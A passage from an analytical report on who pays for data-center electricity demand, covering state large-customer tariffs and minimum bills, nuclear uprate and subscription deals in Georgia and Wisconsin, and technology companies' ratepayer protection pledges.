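| Ohio (AEP Ohio) | Ordered 9 July 2025; in force since 23 July 2025 | Data centers above 25 MW | Up to 85 percent | A ramp of up to 4 years, plus 8 |
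| Pennsylvania | Model adopted 30 April 2026; not binding | 50 MW alone or 100 MW as a group | 80 percent | At least 5 years after any ramp |
| New Jersey | Law signed 7 July 2026; detailed rules still to come | Threshold of 50 MW or less | 85 percent | 10 years |
| Illinois (ComEd) | Federal agreements; state approved higher deposits on 19 March 2026 | 50 MW or more for the agreements | Payments tied to requested transmission use | 10 years |
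| Maryland | State law, with detailed regulations proposed | First 100 MW, since lowered | Left to detailed rules | Left to detailed rules |

Virginia has created a separate rate class, as AlSammarraie notes, but no data center has paid the new minimum bills yet. The class includes only customers whose average demand is at least 75 percent of their peak, which leaves out many factories.

Virginia's generation minimum could also affect deals like Google's and Amazon's. Some large customers in Virginia can buy power from a competing supplier, such as Constellation, instead of Dominion. Under the new rules, most new GS-5 customers who do this will still owe Dominion's 60 percent generation minimum. The commission reasoned that Dominion has to plan and build power plants years ahead for customers who might come back. Neither Google nor Amazon has said whether its nuclear contract will supply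 data centers in Virginia.

AEP Ohio's formula sets a lower minimum percentage for smaller projects. A 50 MW data center pays for at least 36.25 MW, or 72.5 percent, and a 100 MW one for at least 82.5 MW. The 85 percent minimum that news accounts usually cite applies from about 117 MW. AEP Ohio adds together all the new data centers a company owns in its area, so the largest companies are likely to reach that level.

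Ohio added other protections in April 2026, when its utilities commission approved a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). New data centers also can't join pilot programs that would let them lower their transmission charges by cutting demand during certain peak hours.

On 5 August, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered AEP Ohio to buy power separately for data centers that use its default electricity supply, and to charge them the full cost (PUCO, 2026). The default supply serves customers without another supplier. Without the order, a large data center could join it when market prices rose and make it more expensive for households.

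In its model for utilities to follow, *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026), the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission says a large customer should pay for any network upgrade that would not have been needed without that customer, even if others benefit. This is stricter than the usual practice in PJM, where the cost goes into the charge for the whole zone. The commission also asks large customers to give $250,000 to $1 million a year to programs for low-income households.

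According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Pennsylvania Regulators Move to Protect Customers from Data Center-Driven Grid Costs*, each utility still has to develop its own version of the model. The model may also leave out many of the largest data centers, because it applies to customers that connect to "the electric distribution system" and those data centers connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines.

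New Jersey's law, the Legislature's *Assembly, No. 796* (2026), goes further than the others. The state commission has until July 2027 to set standards, and utilities then have 180 days to propose rates. If a data center fails and its collateral falls short, the commission can recover the difference from other large data centers instead of households. In an emergency, utilities must cut power to large data centers before households, with exceptions for critical uses. FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut power to new data centers first, partly because the plan intruded on state authority.

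Under the New Jersey law, data centers that utilities had already approved are also exempt from the payment guarantee and collateral rules. An earlier draft let the commission relax these rules for data centers that brought their own supply. The final text omits that general exception, although Utility Dive describes the signed law as including it. The law does reduce a data center's share of backstop costs if the data center has paid for new supply or for cuts in demand.

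In Illinois, the utility ComEd asks developers of projects of 50 MW or more to sign federally regulated agreements guaranteeing ten years of transmission payments. Eight of the 11 customers it approached signed, for more than 6,500 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Chicago's Biggest Electricity Company Inks Deals to Keep Data Centers From Boosting Energy Bills*. The federal regulator, FERC, accepted an agreement with the developer Aligned because experienced companies had negotiated it freely. FERC did not separately check whether the terms were reasonable, according to its *Docket No. ER26-838-000*.

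ComEd also wanted to make retail service depend on signing such an agreement. NRG Energy, a competing electricity supplier, objected that a state commission has no authority over transmission terms. The Illinois commission approved higher deposits in March 2026 but called its order an "important first step" and opened further proceedings (Dougherty and Hytrek, 2026, *Regulators OK ComEd's plan to increase deposit costs for large-load projects*). ComEd previously charged every large project a flat $1 million deposit, according to the Daily Herald.

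Maryland's original law covered only customers of 100 MW or more. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) argued in January that the proposed regulations were too vague about collateral and who would pay for infrastructure. The state's Utility Relief Act has since lowered the threshold, according to Lapp (2026), but its protections cover only the costs of data centers in Maryland.

### A 100 MW customer that uses 40 MW

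This example applies Virginia's rules to a data center that reserves 100 MW, finishes ramping up and then uses only 40 MW. It assumes Dominion has built enough wires and power plants to serve all 100 MW. The charges per megawatt are round numbers, not Dominion's rates.

| | Yearly charge per MW | Cost of serving 100 MW | Customer pays without a minimum | Customer pays with the minimum | Left for others |
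|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | $10,000 | $1.0 million | $0.4 million | $0.85 million | $0.15 million |
| Transmission | $50,000 | $5.0 million | $2.0 million | $4.25 million | $0.75 million |
| Generation | $100,000 | $10.0 million | $4.0 million | $6.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Total | $160,000 | $16.0 million | $6.4 million | $11.1 million | $4.9 million |

The data center owes $11.1 million a year, plus the cost of the energy it uses. Without the minimum, it would owe $6.4 million and leave other customers to cover $9.6 million, so the rule cuts the shortfall by about half. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from generation, where the minimum is lower.

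Other customers might not have to pay the remaining $4.9 million. Dominion could use the 60 MW of generation the data center leaves unused to serve someone else, or it could buy less capacity from PJM. At the current price of $325 per megawatt per day, 60 MW of accredited capacity is worth about $7.1 million a year, which is more than the shortfall. At the 2024/25 price, it would be worth only $0.6 million. Other customers are most at risk of paying the shortfall if data center growth slows across the region and capacity becomes cheap again.

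With three years' notice, the data center could also reduce its reservation to 80 MW for free. Its minimum bill would then fall to $8.9 million a year, and others could have to cover $7.1 million.

If the data center shut down with eight years left on its original contract, it would owe an exit fee of about $89 million. Dominion would still hold about $86 million of the data center's collateral, or $26 million if it had received the full credit discount.

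In Ohio, the same customer would pay for 82.5 MW of delivery service. At the same charges for wires, it would pay $4.95 million of the $6 million cost, and others would pay the remaining $1.05 million. AEP Ohio doesn't own power plants for these customers, so its minimum bill doesn't need to cover the cost of any.

### Why the terms don't stop capacity prices rising

In states where generators compete, these terms mostly protect customers from paying for unused wires. A data center can pay its minimum bill in full and still raise the price that everyone pays for capacity.

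Minimum bills can also affect PJM's demand forecasts. As of September 2025, data center projects totaling 13,000 MW had paid for a formal study in Ohio. AEP, the parent company of AEP Ohio, multiplied this by the 85 percent minimum and asked PJM to add 11,100 MW to its long-term forecast, with the growth starting in 2031 (AEP, 2025). But a customer has to pay for the minimum whether or not it uses that much power.

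If PJM bought capacity for 85 MW and the data center in the example used only 40 MW, other customers might have to pay for the remaining 45 MW. At $325 per megawatt per day, that would cost $5.3 million a year, about five times the shortfall for wires in Ohio. Virginia's order has a similar gap because its generation minimum excludes the cost of PJM capacity.

States where utilities own power plants, including Virginia in PJM and Georgia and Wisconsin outside it, can protect customers from more of the generation costs. In other states, a commission would have to persuade or require data centers to bring new supply. Pennsylvania's commission declined to require it. Constellation had argued that such a rule would discriminate against large customers and could make the shortage worse.

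A state acting alone would also have little effect. Brian Lipman, who represents New Jersey ratepayers, said in WHYY's *N.J. General Assembly passes bill requiring large data centers to pay for their grid upgrades* that if only New Jersey required new generation, data centers would "just go across the river to Pennsylvania". New Jersey customers would face the same price increases without the economic benefits.

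New Jersey's law instead encourages data centers to pay for new clean power or for reductions in other customers' demand. It also requires them to pay their share of PJM's backstop procurement, which relies on states to assign its costs to the right customers.

### Whether fewer speculative projects applied

Ohio provides the best evidence so far. AEP Ohio had about 30,000 MW of proposed data centers before its new rules. When it asked developers to pay for a formal study, projects totaling about 13,000 MW remained, according to Highland County Press' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff working, critics aren't buying it*. Developers eventually signed contracts for 5,642 MW, less than a fifth of the original total.

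The study fee was at most $100,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of a large data center. More than half of the proposed demand still disappeared at this step, which suggests that many projects were at an early stage or that developers were considering several sites. The later drop is harder to interpret because some developers with real projects may have found the terms too expensive or gone to another state.

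The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says the 30,000 MW was speculative and has challenged the rules in the Ohio Supreme Court, WOWO reported. If the association is right, the rules removed projects that were unlikely to be built. That would still be useful, because a utility could otherwise build for those projects or include them in its forecasts.

New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* puts all of AEP Ohio's signed data center contracts at nearly 18,000 MW, above the 8,000 to 10,500 MW that its customers have used at peak in recent years. About two-thirds of that demand is under contracts signed before the new rules, and these customers keep their old contract lengths and collateral terms. The protections on new contracts therefore cover only about a third of the expected growth.

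### Objections from data centers and other businesses

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed Ohio's rules and proposed an alternative. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) says their proposal would have moved more costs to households. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that long contracts and high exit fees could drive investment to other states. Developers have since signed for 5,642 MW under the rules, so the terms have not stopped growth, though more might have signed under easier terms.

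In Virginia, large customers wanted the commission to calculate their minimum demand from a 12-month rolling average, which would have made a short drop in use less costly. The commission refused but allowed an exemption for planned maintenance.

Companies also disagreed over which customers need special terms. Google and Amazon supported Pennsylvania's 50 MW threshold, while the utilities PPL and FirstEnergy wanted 200 MW so that the rules would cover fewer factories. PPL also argued that Pennsylvania shouldn't copy states where utilities build power plants for large customers, because Pennsylvania's utilities would lose less if a customer left. The commission kept the lower threshold because a higher one could miss customers that strain the grid. PPL's argument is a good reason for smaller financial guarantees in Pennsylvania, but a utility can still be left with an expensive substation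 if a 50 MW data center leaves.

Ohio manufacturers object to the rules for a different reason. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) reports that the association's expert witness warned they could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers". It also notes that AEP told investors minimum payments were helping raise its revenue.

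Other customers benefit from that revenue only if the commission passes it on. Virginia's commission has not yet decided what Dominion should do with exit fees. It told the company to report any it collects and propose how to treat the money in a future rate case.

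## Nuclear deals inside regulated utilities: Georgia and Wisconsin

Georgia Power and Wisconsin's We Energies are regulated utilities outside PJM, so they can charge their customers for power plants if the state commission approves. A nuclear deal with either one can therefore raise household bills, or lower them if the technology company pays enough.

### How plant spending reaches bills

When a regulated utility builds or upgrades a plant, it adds the spending to its rate base, the total investment that customers have not yet repaid. Each year it can then collect:

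yearly charge = running costs + depreciation + (rate base × allowed return)

Customers repay the original spending in installments through depreciation. Part of the return covers interest on the utility's debt, and the rest is profit for its shareholders. The table shows what customers would owe for a $500 million upgrade, before running costs and taxes, if they repaid it over 25 years at a 7 percent return.

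| | Rate base at start of year | Depreciation | Return | Customers owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $500 million | $20 million | $35 million | $55 million |
| Year 10 | $320 million | $20 million | $22 million | $42 million |
| Year 25 | $20 million | $20 million | $1 million | $21 million |
| All 25 years | | $500 million | $455 million | $955 million |

Customers pay about $1.91 for every dollar the utility spends. Spending more therefore raises the utility's profit, as long as the commission finds the spending prudent, meaning reasonable given what managers knew at the time.

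If a data center pays $40 million a year toward this upgrade, other customers owe only $15 million in the first year. But the commission normally resets rates only in a rate case, so the utility may keep extra revenue it collects between cases unless the commission has ordered otherwise.

### Google's agreement with Georgia Power

On 21 September 2026, Georgia Power asked the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) to approve an agreement with Google on uprates at four reactors, Vogtle 1 and 2 and Hatch 1 and 2. The uprates would add 96 MW, counting only Georgia Power's share of the two plants, which it co-owns with other utilities. In its 2025 plan, the company had proposed adding 112 MW at the same reactors between 2028 and 2034 and said the extra power would need no new transmission, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

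Georgia Power will initially pay for the work on its nuclear reactors. It plans to offset some of the cost with federal and state tax credits and a pending federal loan guarantee, according to *Georgia Power nuclear reactors to get huge face-lift, paid partly by Google* (Swartz, 2026). Google will pay a premium for the new electricity through a subscription.

The electricity will go to everyone on Georgia Power's system. Jacob Hawkins, a Georgia Power spokesman, said in 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Power, Google propose partnership to upgrade Georgia nuclear plants* (2026) that the agreement isn't tied to any particular data center. In return for its fee, Google gets the power's environmental attributes as zero-emission credits. World Nuclear News' *Google agreement to support Georgia plant uprates* (2026) reports that Georgia Power has created a new tariff for this, called NU-1, and says the structure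 "helps protect" other customers from the added costs. Google made a stronger promise in PJM, where it said other customers would bear none of the added costs.

Georgia Power projects $900 million in customer benefits over the reactors' remaining lives. Google repeats the figure in its own announcement. Outsiders can't check it against the contract, because Georgia Power redacted the entire document.

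To narrow down what the $900 million could mean, suppose the benefits last 25 years and the added capacity produces 92 percent of its maximum output, or about 774,000 megawatt-hours a year.

- If $900 million is a simple total, the benefit is $36 million a year, or $47 per megawatt-hour. Spread evenly over Georgia Power's 2.8 million customers, it comes to about $1 a month each.
- If it is the value in today's money, discounted at 7 percent, the benefit is about $77 million a year, or $100 per megawatt-hour.

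The second amount would be very high for a premium over the ordinary price of electricity. The $900 million figure is therefore probably a simple total, unless the utility also counted the value of the power. Spread over 25 years, that total is worth about $420 million today.

It is also unclear whether Georgia Power has already subtracted the cost of the uprates from the $900 million. At $4,800 per kilowatt, the average for Google's uprates in PJM, 96 MW would cost about $460 million, and customers would owe about $880 million over 25 years. If the $900 million is everything Google will pay, it would roughly cover the $880 million, and other customers would get the electricity for little more than the price of fuel. If the $900 million is what remains after subtracting the cost, customers would be much better off.

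Even then, bills may not fall. Georgia Power told the commission it expects "downward pressure" on rates. Swartz explains that this typically means rates are lower than they would have been otherwise.

The commission approved the Vogtle uprates in 2025 but had allowed only "preliminary planning, licensing and engineering" for Hatch, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026). The commission now has to decide on the Hatch work, the new tariff and the agreement with Google. Some groups have raised concerns about environmental risks and possible extra costs for ratepayers, 95.5 WSB reported. Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power's data center gas* says the commission will have its first Democratic majority in 30 years.

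### Who paid for the overrun at Vogtle

Georgia Power's customers have recent experience with a nuclear project that ran late and over budget. Vogtle 3 and 4, the two reactors next to the ones Google is helping to upgrade, were supposed to cost about $14 billion and start in 2016 and 2017. The second reactor entered service in April 2024, and the total cost for all the owners was about $35 billion.

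Georgia Power owns a little under half of the two reactors. The commission originally approved about $4.4 billion for the company's share of construction, but the company spent a little over $10 billion. Under a settlement with the commission's staff, customers would repay $7.562 billion of this, which Georgia Power (2023) said would add about 5 percent to rates. Customers therefore covered roughly $3 billion of the overrun of around $6 billion, and shareholders covered the rest.

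That figure leaves out much of what the delay cost customers. Georgia let the utility charge them for the project's financing during construction. In March 2023, this charge added 4.3673 percent to a customer's base bill, according to Georgia Power's *Nuclear Construction Cost Recovery Schedule* (2023). A household with a monthly base bill of $100 paid $4.37 toward financing two reactors that were not yet in commercial service.

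The commission put some pressure on Georgia Power. It cut the profit the company could earn during construction, and the settlement would cut that profit to zero if the last reactor missed its schedule, according to AlbanyCEO's *PSC's Public Interest Advocacy Staff & Georgia Power Reach Agreement* (2023). At an earlier stage, Georgia Power also agreed to absorb $694 million of construction costs.

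The other owners include electric cooperatives and city utilities, which have no outside shareholders to take a loss. Their customers had to pay for overruns on these owners' shares, except for what Georgia Power agreed to cover.

### Why an uprate is less risky

An uprate avoids the parts of building a new reactor that went most wrong at Vogtle, because the containment building, cooling water supply and grid connection already exist. It also costs much less. If the Georgia uprates cost 20 percent more than the $460 million estimated above and Google's fee stayed the same, customers would pay an extra $176 million over 25 years, or about $2.50 a year each.

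Work on old plants can still cost more than expected. At the Monticello reactor in Minnesota, the utility Xcel Energy expected a life extension and a 71 MW uprate to cost $320 million. The final cost was $748 million, including financing. Minnesota's utility commission let Xcel recover all of it from customers but refused to let it earn a return on $333 million of that amount.

If Georgia Power's uprates went over budget by as much as Monticello's did, the extra cost to customers would be larger than the $900 million benefit. The regulator could disallow some of the extra cost, and Google's contract might cover some, but the public terms don't guarantee either.

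A delay would probably cost less than it did at Vogtle, because the reactors can keep producing their current output until crews are ready to start. Once a reactor is shut for the work, though, Georgia Power has to generate or buy replacement power for every extra week it is offline, and customers normally pay for the fuel.

### Georgia's rules for large customers

Google's subscription supports 96 MW of new supply. Georgia Power's expansion for data centers is about a hundred times as large, so the rules for data center customers affect household bills far more than the subscription does.

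The Georgia PSC says that in January 2025 it allowed Georgia Power to set minimum bills and require longer contracts for new customers above 100 MW. The utility must show each of these contracts to the commission's staff at least 30 days before signing, and the staff can object, according to The Current GA (2026). They can do so if the terms don't adequately protect existing customers from the cost of serving the new one.

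The largest test so far was a contract for OpenAI's 3,200 MW data center near Savannah. The staff objected, and Georgia Power extended the review to avoid missing the deadline. The staff then approved the contract with added protections for ratepayers, according to *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026). OpenAI will pay for all the infrastructure needed to serve the site and let Georgia Power cut its supply by up to 1,000 MW at peak times, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*.

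Critics wanted a stricter review. A letter published by the environmental group NRDC (2026) asked the staff to object formally, arguing that waiting for a future rate case to find flaws in a contract "may be too late". By then, the utility could already have built plants for a customer whose guaranteed payments don't cover the cost.

In December 2025, the commission approved about 9,900 MW of new resources. According to AJC (2025), the commission's staff had recommended approving about a third of that outright and rejecting 2,400 MW, citing Vogtle as a reason to doubt that Georgia Power would finish on time and on budget. In return for the approval, Georgia Power promised that revenue from large customers would bring at least $556 million a year in benefits, or about $102 a year for a typical household, according to its *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers*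 (2025). After the OpenAI contract, it raised those projections to about $950 million and $180 a year, starting in 2029.

The new projection covers only 2029 to 2031, but customers will pay for the new plants for decades. The Southern Environmental Law Center puts the plants' lifetime cost at $50 billion to $60 billion and warns that existing customers could pay most of it if the demand forecast is wrong (SELC, 2025). The commission describes the utility's promise as a backstop against stranded costs, but the promise protects customers only for the three years in the projection.

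### Oracle and Point Beach

Under a Wisconsin deal announced on 2 October 2026, Oracle will take over some of the cost of electricity that We Energies already buys for all its customers. The deal adds no new nuclear output.

We Energies owned the Point Beach nuclear plant until 2007, when it sold the plant to NextEra Energy and signed a contract to keep buying most of the output. The sale removed the plant from the utility's rate base, and customers now pay for its electricity as purchased power, which Wisconsin counts as a fuel cost. The contract runs to 2033, and its price rises steeply each year, according to Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies signs 20-year Point Beach nuclear power deal* (2026).

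Oracle would subscribe to 10 to 20 percent of the plant's output for the data center campus it is developing with OpenAI in Port Washington (Kiefer (2026), in *We Energies Makes Deal to Power Oracle Data Center with Nuclear Energy*). We Energies expects this to save its other customers about $300 million over five years. The state commission still has to approve the deal, and the utility said it would file the full details in the coming months (Conway (2026), in *We Energies agreement with Oracle expected to save customers approximately $300 million*).

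Other customers will need to replace the power Oracle takes, so they save money only if the replacement is cheaper than Point Beach power. Suppose, for illustration, that Point Beach power costs $100 per megawatt-hour and Oracle takes 15 percent of the roughly 1,200 MW plant's output, or 1.45 million megawatt-hours a year.

| Cost of replacement power per MWh | Effect on other customers over five years |
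|---|---|
| $60 | $290 million saved |
| $80 | $145 million saved |
| $100 | no change |
| $110 | $73 million more |

The first row is close to the utility's estimate, so $300 million is a plausible saving if replacement power is much cheaper. That saving would be harder to achieve if data centers pushed up prices in the regional market where We Energies buys power.

We Energies hasn't said exactly what will replace Oracle's share. On the day it announced the deal, it asked the commission to approve a new gas plant that would more than double the output of its Fox Energy Center site. Kiefer describes the application as separate. If We Energies needs the plant partly because of data centers, the plant's cost should count against the $300 million, unless the data centers pay for it.

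In 2025, We Energies proposed a separate tariff to address that problem. Customers of 500 MW or more would pay for the power plants built to serve them, so that those costs would stay out of household rates. The utility also says that Oracle will fully fund the energy costs of its campus. The tariff would cover new plants, while the Point Beach subscription shifts part of an old and expensive contract to Oracle.

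We Energies has also agreed to buy about 86 percent of Point Beach's output for another 20 years after 2033. The utility says the new contract will save money compared with the current one, but a consumer group has questioned whether the price is too high (Schulz, 2026, *We Energies Deal Would Buy Power From Point Beach Nuclear Plant*). The estimated savings from Oracle cover five years, so they don't show who will pay for Oracle's share through the 2050s.

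### Overruns, delays and early departures

The table shows who is likely to lose money under each arrangement. None of the contracts is public, so it is based on the usual rules for each kind of deal.

| | Google and Georgia Power | Oracle and We Energies | Google and Amazon with Constellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work costs too much | Customers pay any prudent cost that Google's fee doesn't cover | There is no new nuclear construction, but replacement power could cost more than expected | Constellation's shareholders pay, unless the contract raises the buyer's price |
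| The project is late | Customers wait for the benefits and may pay for replacement power | If the data center is late, customers may keep paying for its share of Point Beach | Constellation loses revenue, and the market stays short of power for longer |
| The technology company leaves early | Customers keep the electricity but lose Google's fee | Oracle's share of the cost returns to other customers | Constellation has to find another buyer |

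An exit fee would reduce the loss in all three cases. If Google left, other customers in Georgia could still use the extra electricity. Wisconsin's customers would be worse off than Georgia's, because We Energies would still have to buy power that costs more than the alternatives.

Households in PJM are the best protected if an uprate fails, but they are more exposed to rising demand. Georgia Power has no capacity auction, so its customers pay more mainly when the utility builds plants for data centers and doesn't recover enough of the cost from those data centers.

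## Company pledges, and who pays if the demand does not arrive

Contracts and state rate rules bind the companies they cover. Technology companies have also made broader promises to protect other people's electricity bills. The best known is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed at the White House on 4 March 2026.

### The federal pledge

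Three of the five commitments in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) concern what customers pay for electricity:

- Companies will "build, bring, or buy" the power their new demand requires from "new or otherwise additive power plants", and pay its full cost.
- They will pay for all the new delivery equipment their data centers need, including network upgrades.
- They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them "whether they use the electricity or not".

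The other two deal with local jobs and with making backup generators available when the grid runs short.

The Google and Amazon uprates are clearly new supply. The 3,200 MW of existing output in the same deals counts toward the pledge only if "otherwise additive" includes reactors that might have closed. The pledge sets no deadline for new supply, so a company could open a data center in 2027, sign up for an uprate due in 2032 and argue that it had complied.

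A bigger gap is that none of the five commitments requires a company to compensate other customers if its demand raises the price of capacity. In a White House proclamation on the day of the signing, President Trump wrote that the companies "guarantee that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs". Taken literally, this would cover households' share of the $6.3 billion that the market monitor attributes to data centers in the latest auction, but the proclamation includes no method for calculating or collecting such a payment.

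On 23 July, the administration extended the pledge to utilities, developers and governors, according to the EPA (2026). In a White House addendum, 23 governors promised to carry out the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". Only four of them govern PJM states: Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia. The governors of Virginia and of the four states with reactors in the Google and Amazon deals did not sign. *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026) reports that Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them.

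The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page now lists Dominion, Exelon and more than 300 other organizations as signatories, but not Constellation. The administration says the signatories cover about 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure doesn't measure how much protection their customers get.

*President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (White House, 2026) lists early benefits, including at least $1.4 billion over 15 years for customers of the Indiana utility NiSource and roughly $2 billion for Entergy's customers in Mississippi. All of its examples are outside PJM, and most involve regulated utilities, so they are weak evidence that the pledge protects households in Maryland or New Jersey.

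### What individual companies promise

Several companies have described their own commitments in more detail. *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Corio, 2026) describes Google's, and Amazon published its own when it signed. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) and OpenAI's *Stargate Community* came out before the federal pledge, as did a promise from Anthropic, which has not signed the pledge.

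| Company and date | Promise | Parts of the bill covered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 4 March 2026 | Pay for "100% of the power our data centers use" and new infrastructure "directly driven by our growth" | Its own energy and capacity, and new wires | Unclear which shared lines count |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Fully pay its data centers' energy costs, including new generation and grid upgrades | Its own energy and capacity, and new wires | No stated payment for higher market prices |
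| Microsoft, 13 January 2026 | Ask regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers | All four parts, where regulators set the price | Only data centers it builds, owns and operates |
| OpenAI, 20 January 2026 | Pay its own way so that its operations don't raise local prices | Depends on the site | Only its Stargate data centers |
| Anthropic, 11 February 2026 | Pay for all grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, and cover price effects where new supply isn't running | New wires, and higher energy and capacity prices | Still exploring what to do about data centers it leases |

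Google's phrase "directly driven by our growth" clearly covers a substation that serves one of its data centers. It is harder to apply to a regional transmission line that PJM plans in response to ten companies growing in Virginia at once.

Microsoft's approach of asking to pay higher rates works best where a state commission controls most of the bill. In Wisconsin, Microsoft supports a rate that would charge very large customers for the electricity needed to serve them. In New Jersey, the commission can't set the wholesale capacity price, so asking it for a higher rate would not bring that price down. Microsoft has also contracted for 7.9 GW of new generation in the neighboring Midwest market, more than double what it now uses there. New supply on that scale would probably help other customers more than a higher rate would.

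OpenAI says it may pay for new supply or grid equipment, depending on the region. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details of OpenAI's and Microsoft's plans were unclear when OpenAI made its announcement.

Anthropic's promise is the only one in the table that explicitly covers higher market prices. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it applies where the company can't bring enough new generation online. Keeping the promise could be expensive. PJM bought about 138,300 MW in its latest auction, so every extra dollar per megawatt per day costs buyers about $50 million a year. If one company's data centers raised the price by $5 per megawatt per day, it would owe other customers up to $250 million a year. Anthropic plans to work with utilities and outside experts to estimate the price effects but has not published a method.

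### Who checks the promises

None of these pledges names an independent auditor or a penalty. Anthropic's plan to use outside experts comes closest to an external check, although the company would presumably choose them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the signers of the federal pledge were making themselves accountable to the president and the American people, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). If a company broke its pledge, it might lose political support or find it harder to get permits. But a household whose bill went up would have no contract with the company to enforce.

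A promise is much easier to enforce when a utility or regulator writes it into a tariff or contract. Power Magazine reported that tariffs approved by Missouri's commission now include Google's Capacity Commitment Framework, which asks large customers to guarantee funding for the supply and equipment they need. A customer there that refused to pay would break the utility's terms of service, and the utility could use the usual remedies. OpenAI's agreement to pay for the infrastructure at its site near Savannah is also enforceable, because it is in a contract with Georgia Power.

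Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, found that only parts of the federal pledge had become binding, and only in some states. They argue that states should turn it into detailed rate rules. The Brookings Institution, which published their commentary, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. McLaughlin (2026), in *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally binding*, reports that North Carolina's governor and attorney general asked Duke Energy, which signed the pledge in July, to make it enforceable.

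Companies have sometimes resisted such rules. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who said the pledge's signers were "simultaneously opposing efforts at the state level to force them to deliver". In Virginia, for example, Google and Amazon wanted upfront payments for their grid connections to be voluntary. That doesn't necessarily contradict the pledge, since a company could pay the same cost over time through its rates. But other customers would then carry the risk that the company leaves before it has finished paying.

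Supporters such as Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, have praised the pledge for letting companies choose between new generation, grid upgrades and special rates. The White House answers doubts about enforcement by pointing out that governors, utilities and developers have now joined. They control many of the decisions that affect bills, but the state commissions that approve rates haven't signed.

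Congress may add a weak legal requirement. A House committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act by 52 votes to 0 on 21 July, according to POWER's *Ratepayer Protection Act*, and the full House passed it in September. After the committee vote, the data center developer Keel Infra explained that the bill would require state commissions to "consider" making customers of 100 MW or more pay the full cost of the upgrades that serve them. A commission could still reject the idea. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" changes already under way in the states (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

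### Whether new supply is still voluntary

AlSammarraie is right that data centers in PJM don't generally have to bring new supply. The federal pledge includes new supply but isn't binding, and none of the state rules described earlier requires it.

In its July announcement, the EPA described a January agreement with governors as "requiring data centers to pay for the generation built on their behalf". But that agreement had no legal force, and FERC has yet to approve PJM's revised backstop. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM's board said "state action will be essential" because PJM can't bill individual data centers directly.

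Pennsylvania might go further. In June, Governor Shapiro proposed standards under which data center developers would pay the full cost of new generation built for them. His administration wants to make the state's sales tax exemption for data centers depend on meeting those standards, according to Klaus and MacCarthy. The exemption will cost the state more than $517 million a year by 2030–31. Losing it would be a real penalty, but a developer could still build without the exemption.

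AlSammarraie asks how long voluntary commitments will last if they become more expensive. Google's existing deal is no longer purely voluntary, because Constellation can enforce the contract. Other ratepayers can't enforce it, and the two companies could renegotiate it without asking them. The main concern is future data centers, because Google doesn't have to sign a similar contract for each one.

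### Twenty-year contracts and short-lived chips

In an essay that nuclear-news reposted, AlSammarraie points out that the power contracts will outlast this year's chips, and says the industry hasn't addressed what happens if demand weakens while its obligations continue.

A company can keep using the power after it replaces its chips, so the age of the chips is not the main problem. If it replaces them every five years, those it installs in late 2026 will be gone by the end of 2031, before the last uprates are running. A contract that starts in 2030 will outlast several more generations. The company can put each new set in the same building and use the same grid connection. If the new chips do more computing per watt, it may do more computing rather than use less power. AlSammarraie himself notes that past gains in efficiency led to larger models and more uses, and that electricity demand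 kept rising.

Demand could still fall short of what utilities expect. Klaus and MacCarthy suggest that investment in AI could collapse, high power costs could push designers toward much more efficient chips, or some companies could lose out to competitors.

In that case, a buyer can use its nuclear power at another data center or resell it. In the earlier example, Google pays $80 per megawatt-hour for the uprates' 7.17 million megawatt-hours a year. If it resells the power at $50, it loses about $215 million a year. At $95, it makes about $108 million. Constellation gets paid in both cases and the reactors keep supplying the grid, so this is a much smaller problem for households than a half-finished power plant would be.

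But if AI demand fell across the region, power prices would probably fall too, and Google would have to resell its contracted power when it was worth least. Households would benefit from the cheaper power, but they would still owe their share of any lines and capacity that PJM and the utilities had bought for the missing data centers. Google can't resell those lines and capacity for them.

### How many projects may never open

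Developers often ask several utilities to serve a single project, Canary Media has reported. Nobody publishes a reliable count of these duplicate requests. If a developer requests 500 MW from each of three utilities and builds only one data center, the requests exceed the real demand by 1,000 MW. If each utility includes only half of the request in its forecast, the combined forecast is still 250 MW too high.

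The available figures measure different things:

| Evidence | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio, 2025 | 30,000 MW fell to 13,000 MW | Proposed demand before and after a paid study requirement |
| Wood Mackenzie, late 2025 | Fell by half in one quarter | New data center announcements |
| Local opposition, 2025 | At least 48 projects worth $156 billion | Projects that opponents blocked or stalled |
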